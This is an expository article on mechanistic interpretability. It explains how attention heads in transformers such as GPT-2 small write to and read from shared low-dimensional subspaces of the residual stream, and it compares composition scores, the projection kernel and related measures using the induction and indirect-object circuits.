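# Shared low-dimensional subspaces for information flow across layers and heads in transformers

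## How attention heads write to and read from a shared vector

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), converts each token into a vector, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. It then uses the final vectors to compute a probability for every possible next token. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of artificial neurons that processes each position separately. Heads in different layers are connected only through a set of shared vectors, one per token position. Every component adds its output to these vectors, and every later component takes its input from them.

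The shared vector has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but a single head uses only a low-dimensional subspace of it, meaning all the weighted sums of a few fixed directions, such as a line or a plane through the origin. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out which algorithms a network's weights implement, have therefore asked whether cooperating heads use the same subspace. If they do, one could find cooperating heads by inspecting the weights, and switch off a behaviour by deleting a few directions.

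### The residual stream

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out most of the vocabulary. They call the shared vector the residual stream. At token position $i$, a layer receives

$$x_i = \mathrm{emb}(t_i) + \mathrm{pos}(i) + \sum_{c} \Delta_c(i),$$

where $\mathrm{emb}(t_i)$ is a vector for the token, $\mathrm{pos}(i)$ a vector for its position, and $\Delta_c(i)$ whatever component $c$ in an earlier layer added there. (Many newer models drop the position vector and bring position in only when they compute attention.) Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, stresses that the equation is exact: the input to any layer is a plain sum of contributions from identifiable sources. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that serves as the standard specimen in this field, the vector has $d = 768$ numbers, and there are 12 layers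 of 12 heads each.

The shared vector is a sum, so it does not store each component's contribution separately. A vector that a head adds in layer 2 is still part of the total in layer 11 unless a component in between adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that a few heads and neurons do this. The individual coordinates also carry no special meaning, because one could rotate the whole 768-dimensional space, rotate every weight matrix to match, and get a model with identical behaviour. It therefore makes more sense to study directions and subspaces than individual coordinates.

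The stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so at the midpoint of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers together have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the later layers have just as many neurons. Components must therefore reuse dimensions, though this doesn't establish whether they do so in an organised way.

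Before a component receives the stream, layer normalisation subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies learned weights and offsets. Everything except the division is a fixed linear map plus a constant, which an analyst can fold into the component's own weights. The division changes only the vector's length, not its direction, so it preserves the geometry of subspaces.

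### What one head does

A head has four weight matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$, each written here with $d$ rows and $d_\text{head}$ columns (768 by 64 in GPT-2 small). At each position $i$, the head computes a query $W_Q^\top x_i$, a key $W_K^\top x_i$ and a value $W_V^\top x_i$, each a vector of 64 numbers. The score for positions $i$ and $j$ is the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at $j$, divided by $\sqrt{d_\text{head}}$. A softmax converts the scores into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one over $j$, and the head "attends" to the positions where these weights are large. The head then averages the values using these weights, multiplies the result by $W_O$ to get a vector of 768 numbers, and adds that vector to the stream at position $i$.

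If one writes these steps out in full, the four matrices only ever occur in two pairs:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_Q W_K^\top x_j}{\sqrt{d_\text{head}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V^\top x_j.$$

The product $W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^\top$ is the head's QK matrix and determines where the head attends. The product $W_{OV} = W_O W_V^\top$ is its OV matrix and determines what the head adds to the stream from the positions it attends to. Both are 768 by 768. Running a model with these multiplied-out matrices would be hugely wasteful, but they are the right things to analyse because rotating the head's 64-dimensional internal vector changes $W_O$ and $W_V$ without changing $W_{OV}$ or affecting the stream.

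"Read" and "write" are shorthand for these multiplications. The head can only add vectors that lie in the span of the columns of $W_O$, which is its write subspace. The columns of $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ span three read subspaces, one each for queries, keys and values. Any part of the stream orthogonal to all three has no effect on the head.

### Projection, rank and singular values

A toy head with $d = 3$ and $d_\text{head} = 2$ shows the linear algebra that the rest of the subject depends on. Suppose its OV matrix is

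$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For an input of $(1, 2, 5)$, $M$ gives an output of $(11, 5, 0)$. The third coordinate of the output is zero for every input, so the write subspace is the plane of the first two coordinates. The rank of a matrix is the dimension of the space its outputs fill, here 2. $M$ also sends $(4, -3, 0)$ to zero, so adding any multiple of that vector to an input does not change the output.

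The singular value decomposition (SVD) breaks any matrix into simple pieces, $M = \sum_k s_k\, u_k v_k^\top$. The $v_k$ are perpendicular input directions of length one, the $u_k$ are perpendicular output directions of length one, and the $s_k$ are non-negative gains, the singular values. For the toy head,

$$M = 5 \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + 1 \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

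Each piece has rank one. The left-hand piece projects the input $(1, 2, 5)$ onto $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$, which gives 2.2, then multiplies by 5 and writes 11 along the first axis. The other piece takes the input's third component, 5, and writes it along the second axis without scaling it. The right singular vectors $v_k$ therefore span what the head reads, and the left singular vectors $u_k$ span what it writes. The squared singular values sum to 26, as do the squared entries of $M$, and the stronger piece accounts for 25 of that total. Keeping only that piece gives a rank-one matrix very close to the original, which is why researchers often work with a matrix's leading singular vectors and discard the rest.

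Projection splits a vector into the part inside a subspace and the part perpendicular to it. If the columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the inside part is $VV^\top x$. For the toy head's read subspace, $(1, 2, 5)$ splits into $(1.32, 1.76, 5)$ and a remainder of $(-0.32, 0.24, 0)$, and $M$ maps the remainder to zero. Replacing $x$ with $VV^\top x$ therefore leaves this head's output unchanged, while replacing it with $x - VV^\top x$ makes the output zero. Researchers use both operations on real models.

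In GPT-2 small, a head's OV matrix has 589,824 entries, but everything the head transmits passes through 64 numbers, so the matrix has at most 64 non-zero singular values. The QK matrix has the same limit. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) note in *Talking Heads* that this conveniently narrows the search for subspaces. But the limit also holds for a head with random, untrained weights, so low rank in a single head follows from the architecture and doesn't show that heads share a subspace. Wang notes that trained heads often have an effective rank far below 64, with most of the gain in a few directions, but this is also a property of individual heads and doesn't establish sharing.

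Overlap alone doesn't prove much, because some of it is unavoidable. The 12 heads in one layer, at 64 dimensions each, could fill all 768 dimensions without overlapping, but the 144 heads in the whole model would need 9,216, so their write subspaces cannot all be independent. How far the overlap between particular heads exceeds chance is more informative. The usual measure of this is the composition score, a normalised size for the product of two heads' matrices.

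### Query, key and value composition

Composition is the use of an earlier head's output by a later head. To see where the earlier head's output can enter, split the stream at each position into that head's contribution $a_i$ and everything else, $b_i$, so that $x_i = a_i + b_i$. The contribution is $a_i = W_{OV}^{w} u_i$, where $w$ marks the earlier head, the writer, and $u_i$ is the attention-weighted average of the stream that it took in. Wang substitutes this into the attention score of a later head $r$, the reader, and gets four terms:

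$$\sqrt{d_\text{head}}\;\text{score}_{ij} = b_i^\top W_{QK}^{r} b_j + b_i^\top W_{QK}^{r} a_j + a_i^\top W_{QK}^{r} b_j + a_i^\top W_{QK}^{r} a_j.$$

The first term does not involve the writer. In the second, the writer's output is at position $j$, which the reader may attend to, so it changes the reader's keys. This is key composition, governed by the matrix $W_{QK}^{r} W_{OV}^{w}$. The third term is query composition, where the writer's output is at position $i$, from which the reader attends. Its governing matrix is $(W_{QK}^{r})^\top W_{OV}^{w}$. The last term has the writer's output at both positions. Wang proves that its normalised size never exceeds that of key composition or query composition, so it is not a separate channel.

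In value composition, the reader attends to a position where the writer has written and passes on what it finds there. The matrix for this is $W_{OV}^{r} W_{OV}^{w}$. Value composition changes what the reader moves, whereas key and query composition change where it attends, so value composition doesn't appear in the attention score. Elhage and colleagues point out that two heads linked by value composition behave like one "virtual" head, whose attention pattern is the product of the two patterns and whose OV matrix is the product of the two OV matrices. Heads linked by key or query composition can't be combined in this way.

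If one of these products is zero, the pair cannot interact in that way on any input. If it is large, the pair can interact but may not do so on a given text. Checking whether it does requires the model's activations, the vectors it computes as it runs. A later head that reads only the third coordinate receives nothing from the toy head. One that reads only the first coordinate receives the strong component but not the weak one, so the channel between the two heads is one-dimensional even though the toy head writes to a two-dimensional subspace.

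### Two circuits that most experiments use

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and the connections between them that accounts for some behaviour. Two circuits recur throughout work on shared subspaces because researchers already knew which of their heads interact and could then look for the directions through which they do so.

The induction circuit continues repeated text. Suppose token A was followed by token B earlier in a passage, and A has just appeared again. A previous-token head, which attends from each position to the one before it, has already added information about A to the stream at B's position. In a later layer, an induction head forms a query from the new A. This query best matches the key at B's position, because that key is computed partly from what the previous-token head wrote there, a link between heads called key composition. The induction head then attends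 to B and copies it, which raises the probability that the model predicts B next.

Elhage and colleagues worked out how induction heads do this in attention-only models with two layers. One-layer models cannot do it because they have no earlier head to shift the information along by one position. The heads kept working on random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of ordinary language could not help, and repeated random tokens have since become a standard test of copying. The researchers later corrected one of their diagrams after finding a bug in their linear algebra code. Key composition with the previous-token head remained as important as before, but two of the induction heads also drew on a head that attends to the last several tokens, so even in a toy model one head may read from several earlier heads.

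Large models have many previous-token heads and many induction heads. To find them, Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, give a model 100 prompts, each a block of 25 random tokens followed by a copy of itself. They rank all heads twice, once by average attention to the preceding token and once by average attention to the token due to be copied. An "induction head" in this sense is a head near the top of the second ranking, and the experimenter chooses the cutoff.

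The second circuit handles indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild* (a different Wang), found that GPT-2 small rates the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences, and traced the behaviour to 26 heads in seven classes. The main chain goes as follows:

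1. Duplicate-token heads, at the second "John", attend to the first "John" and write a signal that this name is a repeat.
2. S-inhibition heads (S for subject), at the end of the sentence, attend to the second "John", take up that signal and write a vector that alters the queries of the next group.
3. Name-mover heads, also at the end of the sentence, attend to the names and copy what they attend to. The altered queries steer them away from "John", so "Mary" gets most of their attention.

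Duplicate-token heads feed inhibition heads through value composition, and inhibition heads feed mover heads through query composition. Together with the induction circuit, which uses key composition, these links give a worked example of each kind. Merullo and colleagues take their test cases from these links. They label heads by layer and number, so 3.0 is a duplicate-token head, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 are inhibition heads, and 9.9 is a name mover.

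Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the links. They ran the model on a sentence but, along one chosen path, replaced a head's output with its output on the same sentence with three unrelated names. They then measured how much the model's preference for "Mary" shrank. This is good causal evidence that one head affects another, but it doesn't show which of the 768 dimensions carry the effect.

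The same paper shows that ablations, experiments that remove or freeze part of a model to see the effect, can be hard to interpret. When the researchers disabled the name movers, other heads that normally contribute little took over the copying. A small drop in performance after an ablation can therefore mean either that the part was unimportant or that other parts compensated for its loss. Setting a head's output to zero gave noisy results, so the researchers replaced it with the head's average output. Their circuit also failed the hardest of their tests, and they left the MLPs out of the analysis, although the model cannot do the task once all MLPs after the first layer are removed. Researchers still use the task as a benchmark, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) cites its single-token answers and controlled templates as reasons.

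### Three claims about sharing

The claim that heads "communicate through a low-dimensional subspace" can mean any of three things, and evidence for the weakest does not support the other two.

The weakest claim is that a pair of heads shares a channel, meaning that one head's output affects one later head through a few directions. Geometric evidence for this would be that the product of the two heads' matrices is larger than it would be if they were randomly oriented, with most of the excess in a few singular directions. Weights alone only show that the route exists, so an intervention is needed to test whether the model uses it. Deleting those directions from the earlier head should change where the later head attends or what it moves, while deleting the earlier head's other directions should not. Merullo and colleagues run such tests by setting individual singular values of a head to zero.

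A stronger claim is that a functional group of heads, such as all the previous-token and induction heads of a model, shares one subspace. Pairwise channels can't establish this, however many there are, because subspaces can overlap in pairs without having any direction common to all of them. In ordinary space, for example, any two of the three coordinate planes meet in a line, but no line lies in all three. Song and colleagues propose a group-wide subspace, which they call a bridge subspace, and test it by removing it from attention calculations or by keeping only that subspace. Passing these tests is necessary but not sufficient. If ten pairs of heads each had a private one-dimensional channel, a ten-dimensional subspace could contain all the channels and pass both tests. Ruling this out requires showing either that the heads are interchangeable or that a subspace estimated from some heads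 in the group works for the rest. One way to test interchangeability is to swap QK matrices among the induction heads, which Song and colleagues also do. The natural controls are random subspaces of the same dimension and random heads in place of the group.

The strongest claim is that all heads in the model share a subspace, whatever their function. This claim is meaningful only if it specifies the subspace's dimension, because every component trivially shares the full 768-dimensional stream. Evidence for it would be a small subspace with which heads of unrelated function align well above chance, and whose deletion impairs many unrelated behaviours by cutting links between heads. Deleting a plane from the stream at every layer and finding that the model can no longer copy repeated random tokens would not be enough. It would show that copying depends on that plane throughout the model, but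 not that heads with other functions communicate through the same plane. A general rise in errors on ordinary text could mean either that the deletion had cut a channel or that it had simply damaged the vector that every component needs.

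## Measuring the overlap between what one head writes and another reads

Showing that two heads overlap more than chance requires a measure of overlap and the value of that measure for unrelated heads. Researchers use several measures that need only the model's weights. These can give conflicting results for the same pair of heads, mainly because some count a head's strong directions more than its weak ones and others don't.

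### The composition score

Let $W$ be the writer's OV matrix, and let $R$ be the reader's QK matrix for key composition, the transpose of that matrix for query composition, or the reader's OV matrix for value composition. The composition score, which Elhage and colleagues introduced, is

$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F \, \lVert W \rVert_F}.$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, or of its squared singular values. It is proportional to the root-mean-square length of the matrix's outputs when inputs are equally likely to point in any direction. $C$ therefore measures how much of the writer's output passes through the reader, relative to the size of both matrices. Wang uses the same formula under the name "coupling coefficient" and extends it to neurons.

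The score becomes easier to interpret once one splits both matrices into their singular directions. Let $p_k$ be the share of the reader's total squared singular values that belongs to its $k$-th input direction, and $q_l$ the same share for the writer's $l$-th output direction. Let $\theta_{kl}$ be the angle between those two directions. Then

$$C^2 = \sum_{k,l} p_k\, q_l \cos^2\theta_{kl}.$$

To prove this, Wang substitutes the two singular value decompositions into $RW$. The middle factor is a small matrix in which each entry is the product of a reader's gain, a cosine and a writer's gain. The outer factors only rotate vectors, so they don't change the Frobenius norm. Squaring the entries, summing them and dividing by the two matrices' squared norms gives the formula.

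The shares on each side sum to one, so $C^2$ is a weighted average of squared cosines and lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 when everything the writer adds is perpendicular to everything the reader responds to. It reaches 1 only if each matrix has rank one and the two directions coincide. Two heads that use the same 64 directions, with equal gain in each, have a $C^2$ of 1/64, so a high score indicates a narrow channel rather than a large shared subspace.

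If one rotates the writer's output directions at random, each squared cosine averages $1/d$, so the whole weighted average does too:

$$\mathbb{E}[C^2] = \frac{1}{d}.$$

This holds for any singular values. In GPT-2 small it gives 0.0013, or a $C$ of about 0.036. The spread around that average does depend on the singular values. Wang derives it exactly, and in terms of the shares it is

$$\mathrm{Var}[C^2] = \frac{2}{(d-1)(d+2)} \Big(\sum_k p_k^2 - \frac{1}{d}\Big)\Big(\sum_l q_l^2 - \frac{1}{d}\Big).$$

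Chance scores spread more widely for heads that concentrate their gain in a few directions, because those scores depend on only a few angles. A raw score that is unusual for one pair of heads can therefore be ordinary for another, so Wang expresses each score as a number of standard deviations from chance. This is a reasonable scale for heads, since the scores formed a nearly symmetric bell shape when he randomly rotated one pair of GPT-2 heads 4,000 times.

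### Principal angles and the projection kernel

One can also compare two heads by their subspaces alone, ignoring the gains, using principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between vectors perpendicular to those already chosen from the same subspace. For example, two different planes through the origin in three-dimensional space meet in a line, so their first principal angle is zero and their second is the usual angle between the planes. If the columns of $U$ and $V$ are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, the singular values of $U^\top V$ are the cosines of the principal angles.

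Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, add up the squared cosines:

$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos^2\theta_i = \lVert U^\top V \rVert_F^2.$$

Here $m$ is the dimension of each subspace, which is 64 for a head in GPT-2 small. The comparison between a writer and a reader's queries uses the span of the writer's $W_O$ and the span of the reader's $W_Q$. It does not use the writer's value matrix or the reader's key matrix. If both subspaces are spanned by subsets of the same set of perpendicular directions, the projection kernel is the number of directions they share. In general it need not be a whole number, because two subspaces can be close without sharing any direction exactly.

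The projection kernel is the same sum of squared cosines as in the expansion of $C^2$, but without the shares $p_k$ and $q_l$. If every direction had equal gain, $C^2$ would equal the projection kernel divided by $m^2$. The kernel's chance value is therefore $m^2/d$, which for GPT-2 small is $64^2/768$, or 5.3 out of a possible 64. Yamagiwa and colleagues also give a variance, which agrees with Wang's formula when all shares are equal and implies a standard deviation of only 0.11. They warn against relying too heavily on significance tests based on these values, because even the trained weights that look most like random ones have a visibly different spread.

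### Two scores from a small copying model

Song and colleagues use two other measures to follow a two-layer transformer with one head per layer as it learns to copy. One of them, the subspace matching score, compares the subspace spanned by the ten strongest output directions of the layer-one OV matrix with the subspace spanned by the ten strongest input directions of the layer-two QK matrix. The score is the largest singular value of $U^\top V$, where the columns of $U$ and $V$ are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces. This is the cosine of the first principal angle, so it equals 1 if the subspaces share even one direction.

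Taking the best match out of many makes the chance level high. For two random $m$-dimensional subspaces of a large $d$-dimensional space, random-matrix theory puts the largest cosine at about

$$2\sqrt{a(1-a)}, \qquad a = \frac{m}{d} < \frac{1}{2}.$$

With ten directions, the chance level is 0.73 in a 64-dimensional stream and 0.23 in a 768-dimensional one. These figures were calculated separately, not taken from Song and colleagues. A score of 0.7 would therefore be near chance in a very small model but far above it in GPT-2 small. A rise in the score during training is still informative, because the chance level stays fixed while the weights change. Song and colleagues also say that averaging over the directions gives similar results, which makes it less likely that one lucky match explains their findings.

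The diagonal score tests something more specific. Let $M = W_{QK}W_{OV}$ be the product that governs key composition between the two heads. The score is

$$z = \frac{\text{mean of } M_{ii} - \text{mean of all } M_{ij}}{\text{standard deviation of all } M_{ij}}.$$

This measure is large when $M$ is roughly a multiple of the identity matrix plus noise. The reading head's attention score then contains a plain dot product between the vector at the current position and the vector the writing head read earlier. An induction head needs roughly this dot product to find a matching token.

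When the average entry of $M$ is close to zero, the diagonal score is nearly the trace of $M$ (the sum of its diagonal entries) divided by its Frobenius norm. For heads of rank 64, it can then range from about −8 to 8. For randomly oriented heads it averages zero, since reversing the sign of one matrix reverses the sign of the score. A low diagonal score doesn't rule out a channel, because the reading head could use the writing head's output to attend to something other than a matching token. The composition score might then be high while the diagonal score stayed near zero.

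| Measure | Extra weight for strong directions | Possible values | Unrelated heads in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| $C^2$ | Yes | 0 to 1 | 0.0013 |
| Projection kernel | No | 0 to 64 | 5.3 |
| Subspace matching score | Only in choosing the top ten | 0 to 1 | About 0.23 |
| Diagonal score | Yes | About −8 to 8 | 0 |

### An example where the measures disagree

As an example, suppose a stream has 10 dimensions, with perpendicular axes $e_1$ to $e_{10}$. The writer has 0.9 of its squared gain on $e_1$ and 0.1 on $e_2$. The reader has 0.9 on $e_2$ and 0.1 on $e_3$. Each head uses a plane, and the two planes share only the $e_2$ direction.

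The matching score, computed on the two planes, is 1, its maximum. The projection kernel is also 1, since one principal angle has a cosine of 1 and the other a cosine of 0. Its chance value is $2^2/10 = 0.4$ with a standard deviation of 0.22, so the pair is nearly three standard deviations above chance. But $C^2$ is $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$, close to its chance value of 0.1 (standard deviation 0.098), so the heads look unrelated by the composition score.

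This information doesn't determine the diagonal score, which also depends on the input direction that causes the writer to add $e_2$ and the query direction that the reader matches against $e_2$. The score is near 1 if those two directions are the same and near 0 if they are perpendicular.

Swapping the writer's gains puts 0.9 on $e_2$ and 0.1 on $e_1$. This doesn't change the planes, so the matching score and the projection kernel stay the same. But $C^2$ rises to 0.81, just below 0.82, the maximum for heads with these shares.

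### How the projection kernel and the composition score compare on real models

Yamagiwa and colleagues began with a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer, where a good measure should pick out the links from previous-token heads to the keys of induction heads. They subtracted the average score of random matrices from each score and set negative values to zero. The projection kernel was large for only two pairs of heads, which linked the two strongest previous-token heads to the strongest induction head. The composition score was large for only one of those pairs and relatively high for many others.

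Across all 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head in GPT-2 small, the two measures ranked the pairs similarly, with rank correlations of 0.885 for queries, 0.844 for keys and 0.866 for values. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations were −0.251, −0.110 and 0.186. Some of this drop comes from the selection, because a pair can enter the group by scoring high on only one measure, and such pairs lower the correlation. Still, the two measures give quite different lists of top pairs, which are the ones researchers go on to study.

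To find out which list is better, the researchers used heads with known roles. They labelled 36 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, taking most labels from the published circuit for indirect object identification and identifying additional previous-token and induction heads by their attention patterns. They then went down each ranking of pairs, recording what share of the heads seen so far had a label (precision) and what share of all labelled heads had appeared (recall). The area under the precision–recall curve is 1 for a perfect ranking and should be roughly 0.25, the share of heads with labels, for a random one.

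They repeated the test on two other small models, BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, with labels from earlier work on the same task. They also tried a simplified composition score, which uses $W_O$ and $W_Q$ (or $W_K$ or $W_V$) instead of the full OV and QK matrices. The table gives the average area over queries, keys and values.

| Model | Composition score | Simplified composition score | Projection kernel |
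|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.265 | 0.303 | 0.395 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.141 | 0.224 | 0.268 |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | 0.190 | 0.222 | 0.251 |

The projection kernel has the best average in all three models, and in GPT-2 small the ordinary composition score is barely better than guessing. But the simplified score, which still weights directions by gain, closes about two-thirds of the gap between the ordinary score and the projection kernel in BLOOM and half in Qwen. Much of the projection kernel's advantage in those models may therefore come from leaving out half of each head's matrices rather than from ignoring gains.

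Results for individual links are also less uniform than the averages. For value links in GPT-2 small, two general-purpose measures of matrix similarity scored 0.409 and 0.428, well above the projection kernel's 0.289. On average, though, they fell far behind it in the other two models. In Qwen, the simplified score was slightly better than the projection kernel for keys (0.379 against 0.369), and the ordinary composition score was better for values (0.156 against 0.137).

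In a further test bearing on whether groups of heads share subspaces, Yamagiwa and colleagues compared matrices of the same type, such as the query matrices of two heads, and checked whether heads with the same role scored high together. The projection kernel's average area in GPT-2 small was 0.047, against 0.013 for the composition score. Only about one pair in 700 is a correct answer for a typical role, so 0.047 is roughly thirty times what a random ranking would get. Heads with the same role tend to use overlapping subspaces, but pairwise evidence can't establish that a whole group shares one.

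The labels behind all of these results come from one task, so an unlabelled pair near the top of a ranking may be a mistake or a real connection that the task doesn't use. The projection kernel also misses some connections that experiments on the task had already found. Its values between the outputs of duplicate-token or induction heads and the keys of S-inhibition heads are small, and none of these links are in its top 30 for keys.

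### Should strong directions count for more?

Yamagiwa and colleagues argue that a few strong directions dominate $C$. For a pair of heads in GPT-2 small, the expansion of $C^2$ has $64 \times 64 = 4{,}096$ terms. In most of the top-scoring pairs they examined, the largest 10 to 100 terms made up most of the total. The terms of the projection kernel were much more even in size. They conclude that $C$ can reflect the alignment of a few directions rather than how far the two whole subspaces overlap.

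They also object that $C$ varies with the size of the weights. In GPT-2 small, QK matrices get smaller with depth and OV matrices get larger. For value composition, $C$ tends to fall as the product of the two norms rises (a rank correlation of −0.386). This objection is weaker, because multiplying a whole matrix by a constant leaves $C$ unchanged, so size alone can't explain the correlation. Heads in different layers presumably also differ in how they spread their gain over directions, or in how those directions align.

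Wang objects to the projection kernel because it ignores the gain of each channel. Suppose a head's key matrix responds to some direction, but its query matrix almost never produces a query that matches it. That direction has almost no effect on where the head attends, and its singular value in the full QK matrix is close to zero, so $C$ gives it almost no weight. A measure based on the key matrix alone counts it in full.

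Wang has the better case when the claim is that two heads communicate through one or two directions. Suppose two heads in GPT-2 small share exactly one direction, each has 30% of its squared gain there, and their other directions are unrelated. $C^2$ is then about 0.09, some 70 times its chance value, while the projection kernel rises only from 5.3 to about 6.2. That rise is far outside the range for random subspaces, but it would be easy to overlook among trained heads, whose overlaps vary much more. The projection kernel is the natural measure if the claim is instead that two heads use much the same 64-dimensional space, since $C^2$ can't exceed 1/64 for heads whose gains are equal across all 64 directions.

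The strength of a signal in a running model depends on the inputs as well as the gains in the weights. $C$ is calculated as if all input directions were equally common, but Yamagiwa and colleagues point out that the vectors in real transformers are far from evenly spread. In the 10-dimensional example, the writer multiplies its weak input by a third as much as its strong one. If the weak input is typically three times as large as the strong one, the writer adds just as much along $e_2$ as along $e_1$, and the channel that $C$ scores at chance level carries half of the output's squared length. The direct way to settle the dispute, which neither paper tries, would be to remove the overlap between pairs that only one measure ranks highly and see which removals change the reader's behaviour.

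### Layer normalisation and rotary position embeddings

Every measure here assumes that the reading head receives the stream unchanged from the writing head, but the layer normalisation between them has learned weights that can change the angles between directions. Suppose an earlier head writes along $(1, 0)$ and a later head reads along $(1, 1)$, so their squared cosine is 0.5. If layer normalisation doubles the first coordinate, the later head in effect reads along $(2, 1)$, and the squared cosine becomes 0.8.

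The result therefore depends on whether these weights are first folded into the reader's matrix. Wang does this, and also removes from every writer the part that mean subtraction would delete anyway. Yamagiwa and colleagues leave layer normalisation out of their main comparison, so the two papers' numbers are not directly comparable. They report that preprocessing the weights changes $C$ substantially, and they consider this a drawback of $C$. They also note that stretching the stream after the writer and undoing the stretch before the reader changes $C$ but leaves the product $RW$ the same. For single directions, the projection kernel is the squared cosine, so it can change too, as the example above shows.

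The division by the standard deviation remains after folding. It doesn't change which writer ranks highest for a given reader, but its size varies across positions and texts. Each link in a chain of several heads introduces another such factor, so the chain's strength is uncertain.

Rotary position embeddings are a bigger problem for queries and keys. The Pythia models that Wang studies use them in place of position vectors, as does the small transformer of Song and colleagues. These embeddings rotate each query and key inside the head by an amount that depends on its position, so the attention score for positions $i$ and $j$ depends on

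$$W_Q\, \mathcal{R}_{i-j}\, W_K^\top,$$

where $\mathcal{R}_{i-j}$ is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two positions. The head therefore has a different QK matrix for every distance. The usual product $W_Q W_K^\top$ is correct only for distance zero, when a token attends to itself.

Rotation that depends on distance can change $C$ a good deal. For example, suppose a head has two internal dimensions, and its query and key matrices both read $e_1$ with gain 3 and $e_2$ with gain 1. At distance zero, its QK matrix has gains of 9 and 1, so 99% of the squared gain is on $e_1$, and a writer that adds only along $e_1$ gets a $C^2$ of 0.99 for key composition. At a distance where the rotation is a quarter turn, each gain of 3 in one matrix is multiplied by the gain of 1 in the other. Both QK gains are then 3, and $C^2$ falls to 0.5 with the same weights.

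The matching score and the diagonal score both depend on the QK matrix, which changes with the distance between tokens when a model uses rotary position embeddings. The projection kernel between full subspaces doesn't have this problem, because a rotation inside the head leaves the spans of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ unchanged, but it also can't show that a channel works at some distances and not at others. Scores for value composition are unaffected because the rotation isn't applied to the OV matrix. For keys and queries, one would have to compute the score at the distances that matter. For a previous-token head's own attention, that distance is always one position, while an induction head may look back ten tokens in one text and a thousand in another.

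In grouped-query attention, which newer models such as Qwen2 use, several heads share the same key and value matrices, so an overlap with those matrices is the same for every head in the group. Yamagiwa and colleagues found many such ties in Qwen2.

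## One- and two-dimensional channels between pairs of heads

A composition score for two whole heads averages over thousands of pairs of directions, so a narrow channel may barely affect it. Merullo and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, heads that interact in the indirect object identification circuit didn't reliably score higher with each other than with random heads. When they scored a head's output directions one at a time, some of these links stood out clearly, each confined to one or two directions.

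### Scoring a head's directions separately

Merullo and colleagues call the 64 rank-one pieces of an OV matrix's SVD its components. They number them from zero in order of decreasing gain, so 8.6.2 is the third-strongest component of head 8.6. They then compute the composition score of each component with the later head. For a component with gain $s_l$, output direction $u_l$ and input direction $v_l$, the formula simplifies to

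$$C_l = \frac{\lVert R\, s_l u_l v_l^\top \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F\, s_l} = \frac{\lVert R u_l \rVert}{\lVert R \rVert_F}.$$

The writer's gain cancels, so a weak component can score as high as a strong one, but the reader's gains still affect the score. The method therefore falls between the ordinary composition score and the projection kernel.

The formula also helps explain why whole-head scores are so noisy. If $q_l$ is a component's share of the writer's total squared gain, then

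$$C^2 = \sum_l q_l\, C_l^2.$$

Suppose all 64 components have equal gain, 63 of them have a chance-level $C_l^2$, and one has ten times that. The whole-head $C^2$ is then only 14% above chance, and ordinary variation among trained heads could easily hide that difference.

Merullo and colleagues compared the 64 components of inhibition head 8.6 with the queries of name mover head 9.9, and component 8.6.2 scored five standard deviations above the mean. The largest of 64 draws from a bell curve is typically a little over two standard deviations above the mean, so this is a clear outlier. Each of the other inhibition heads also had one dominant component. For value composition with the inhibition heads, duplicate-token head 3.0 had two outlier components, 3.0.1 and 3.0.2. On long sequences of random tokens with some repeats, these two components separated repeated tokens from new ones quite well.

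Merullo and colleagues got a negative result for key composition when they scored the components of previous-token head 4.11 against the keys of induction head 5.5 and found no outlier. This is possibly because the induction circuit has more information to transmit. A duplicate-token head only has to mark a token as repeated, while a previous-token head has to transmit which of about 50,000 tokens came before, and one or two dimensions are unlikely to hold that. Merullo and colleagues don't test this explanation, and a single pair of heads is weak evidence about key composition in general. Still, Song and colleagues' claim about a group-wide subspace concerns the induction circuit, so narrow channels between inhibition heads and name movers don't directly support it.

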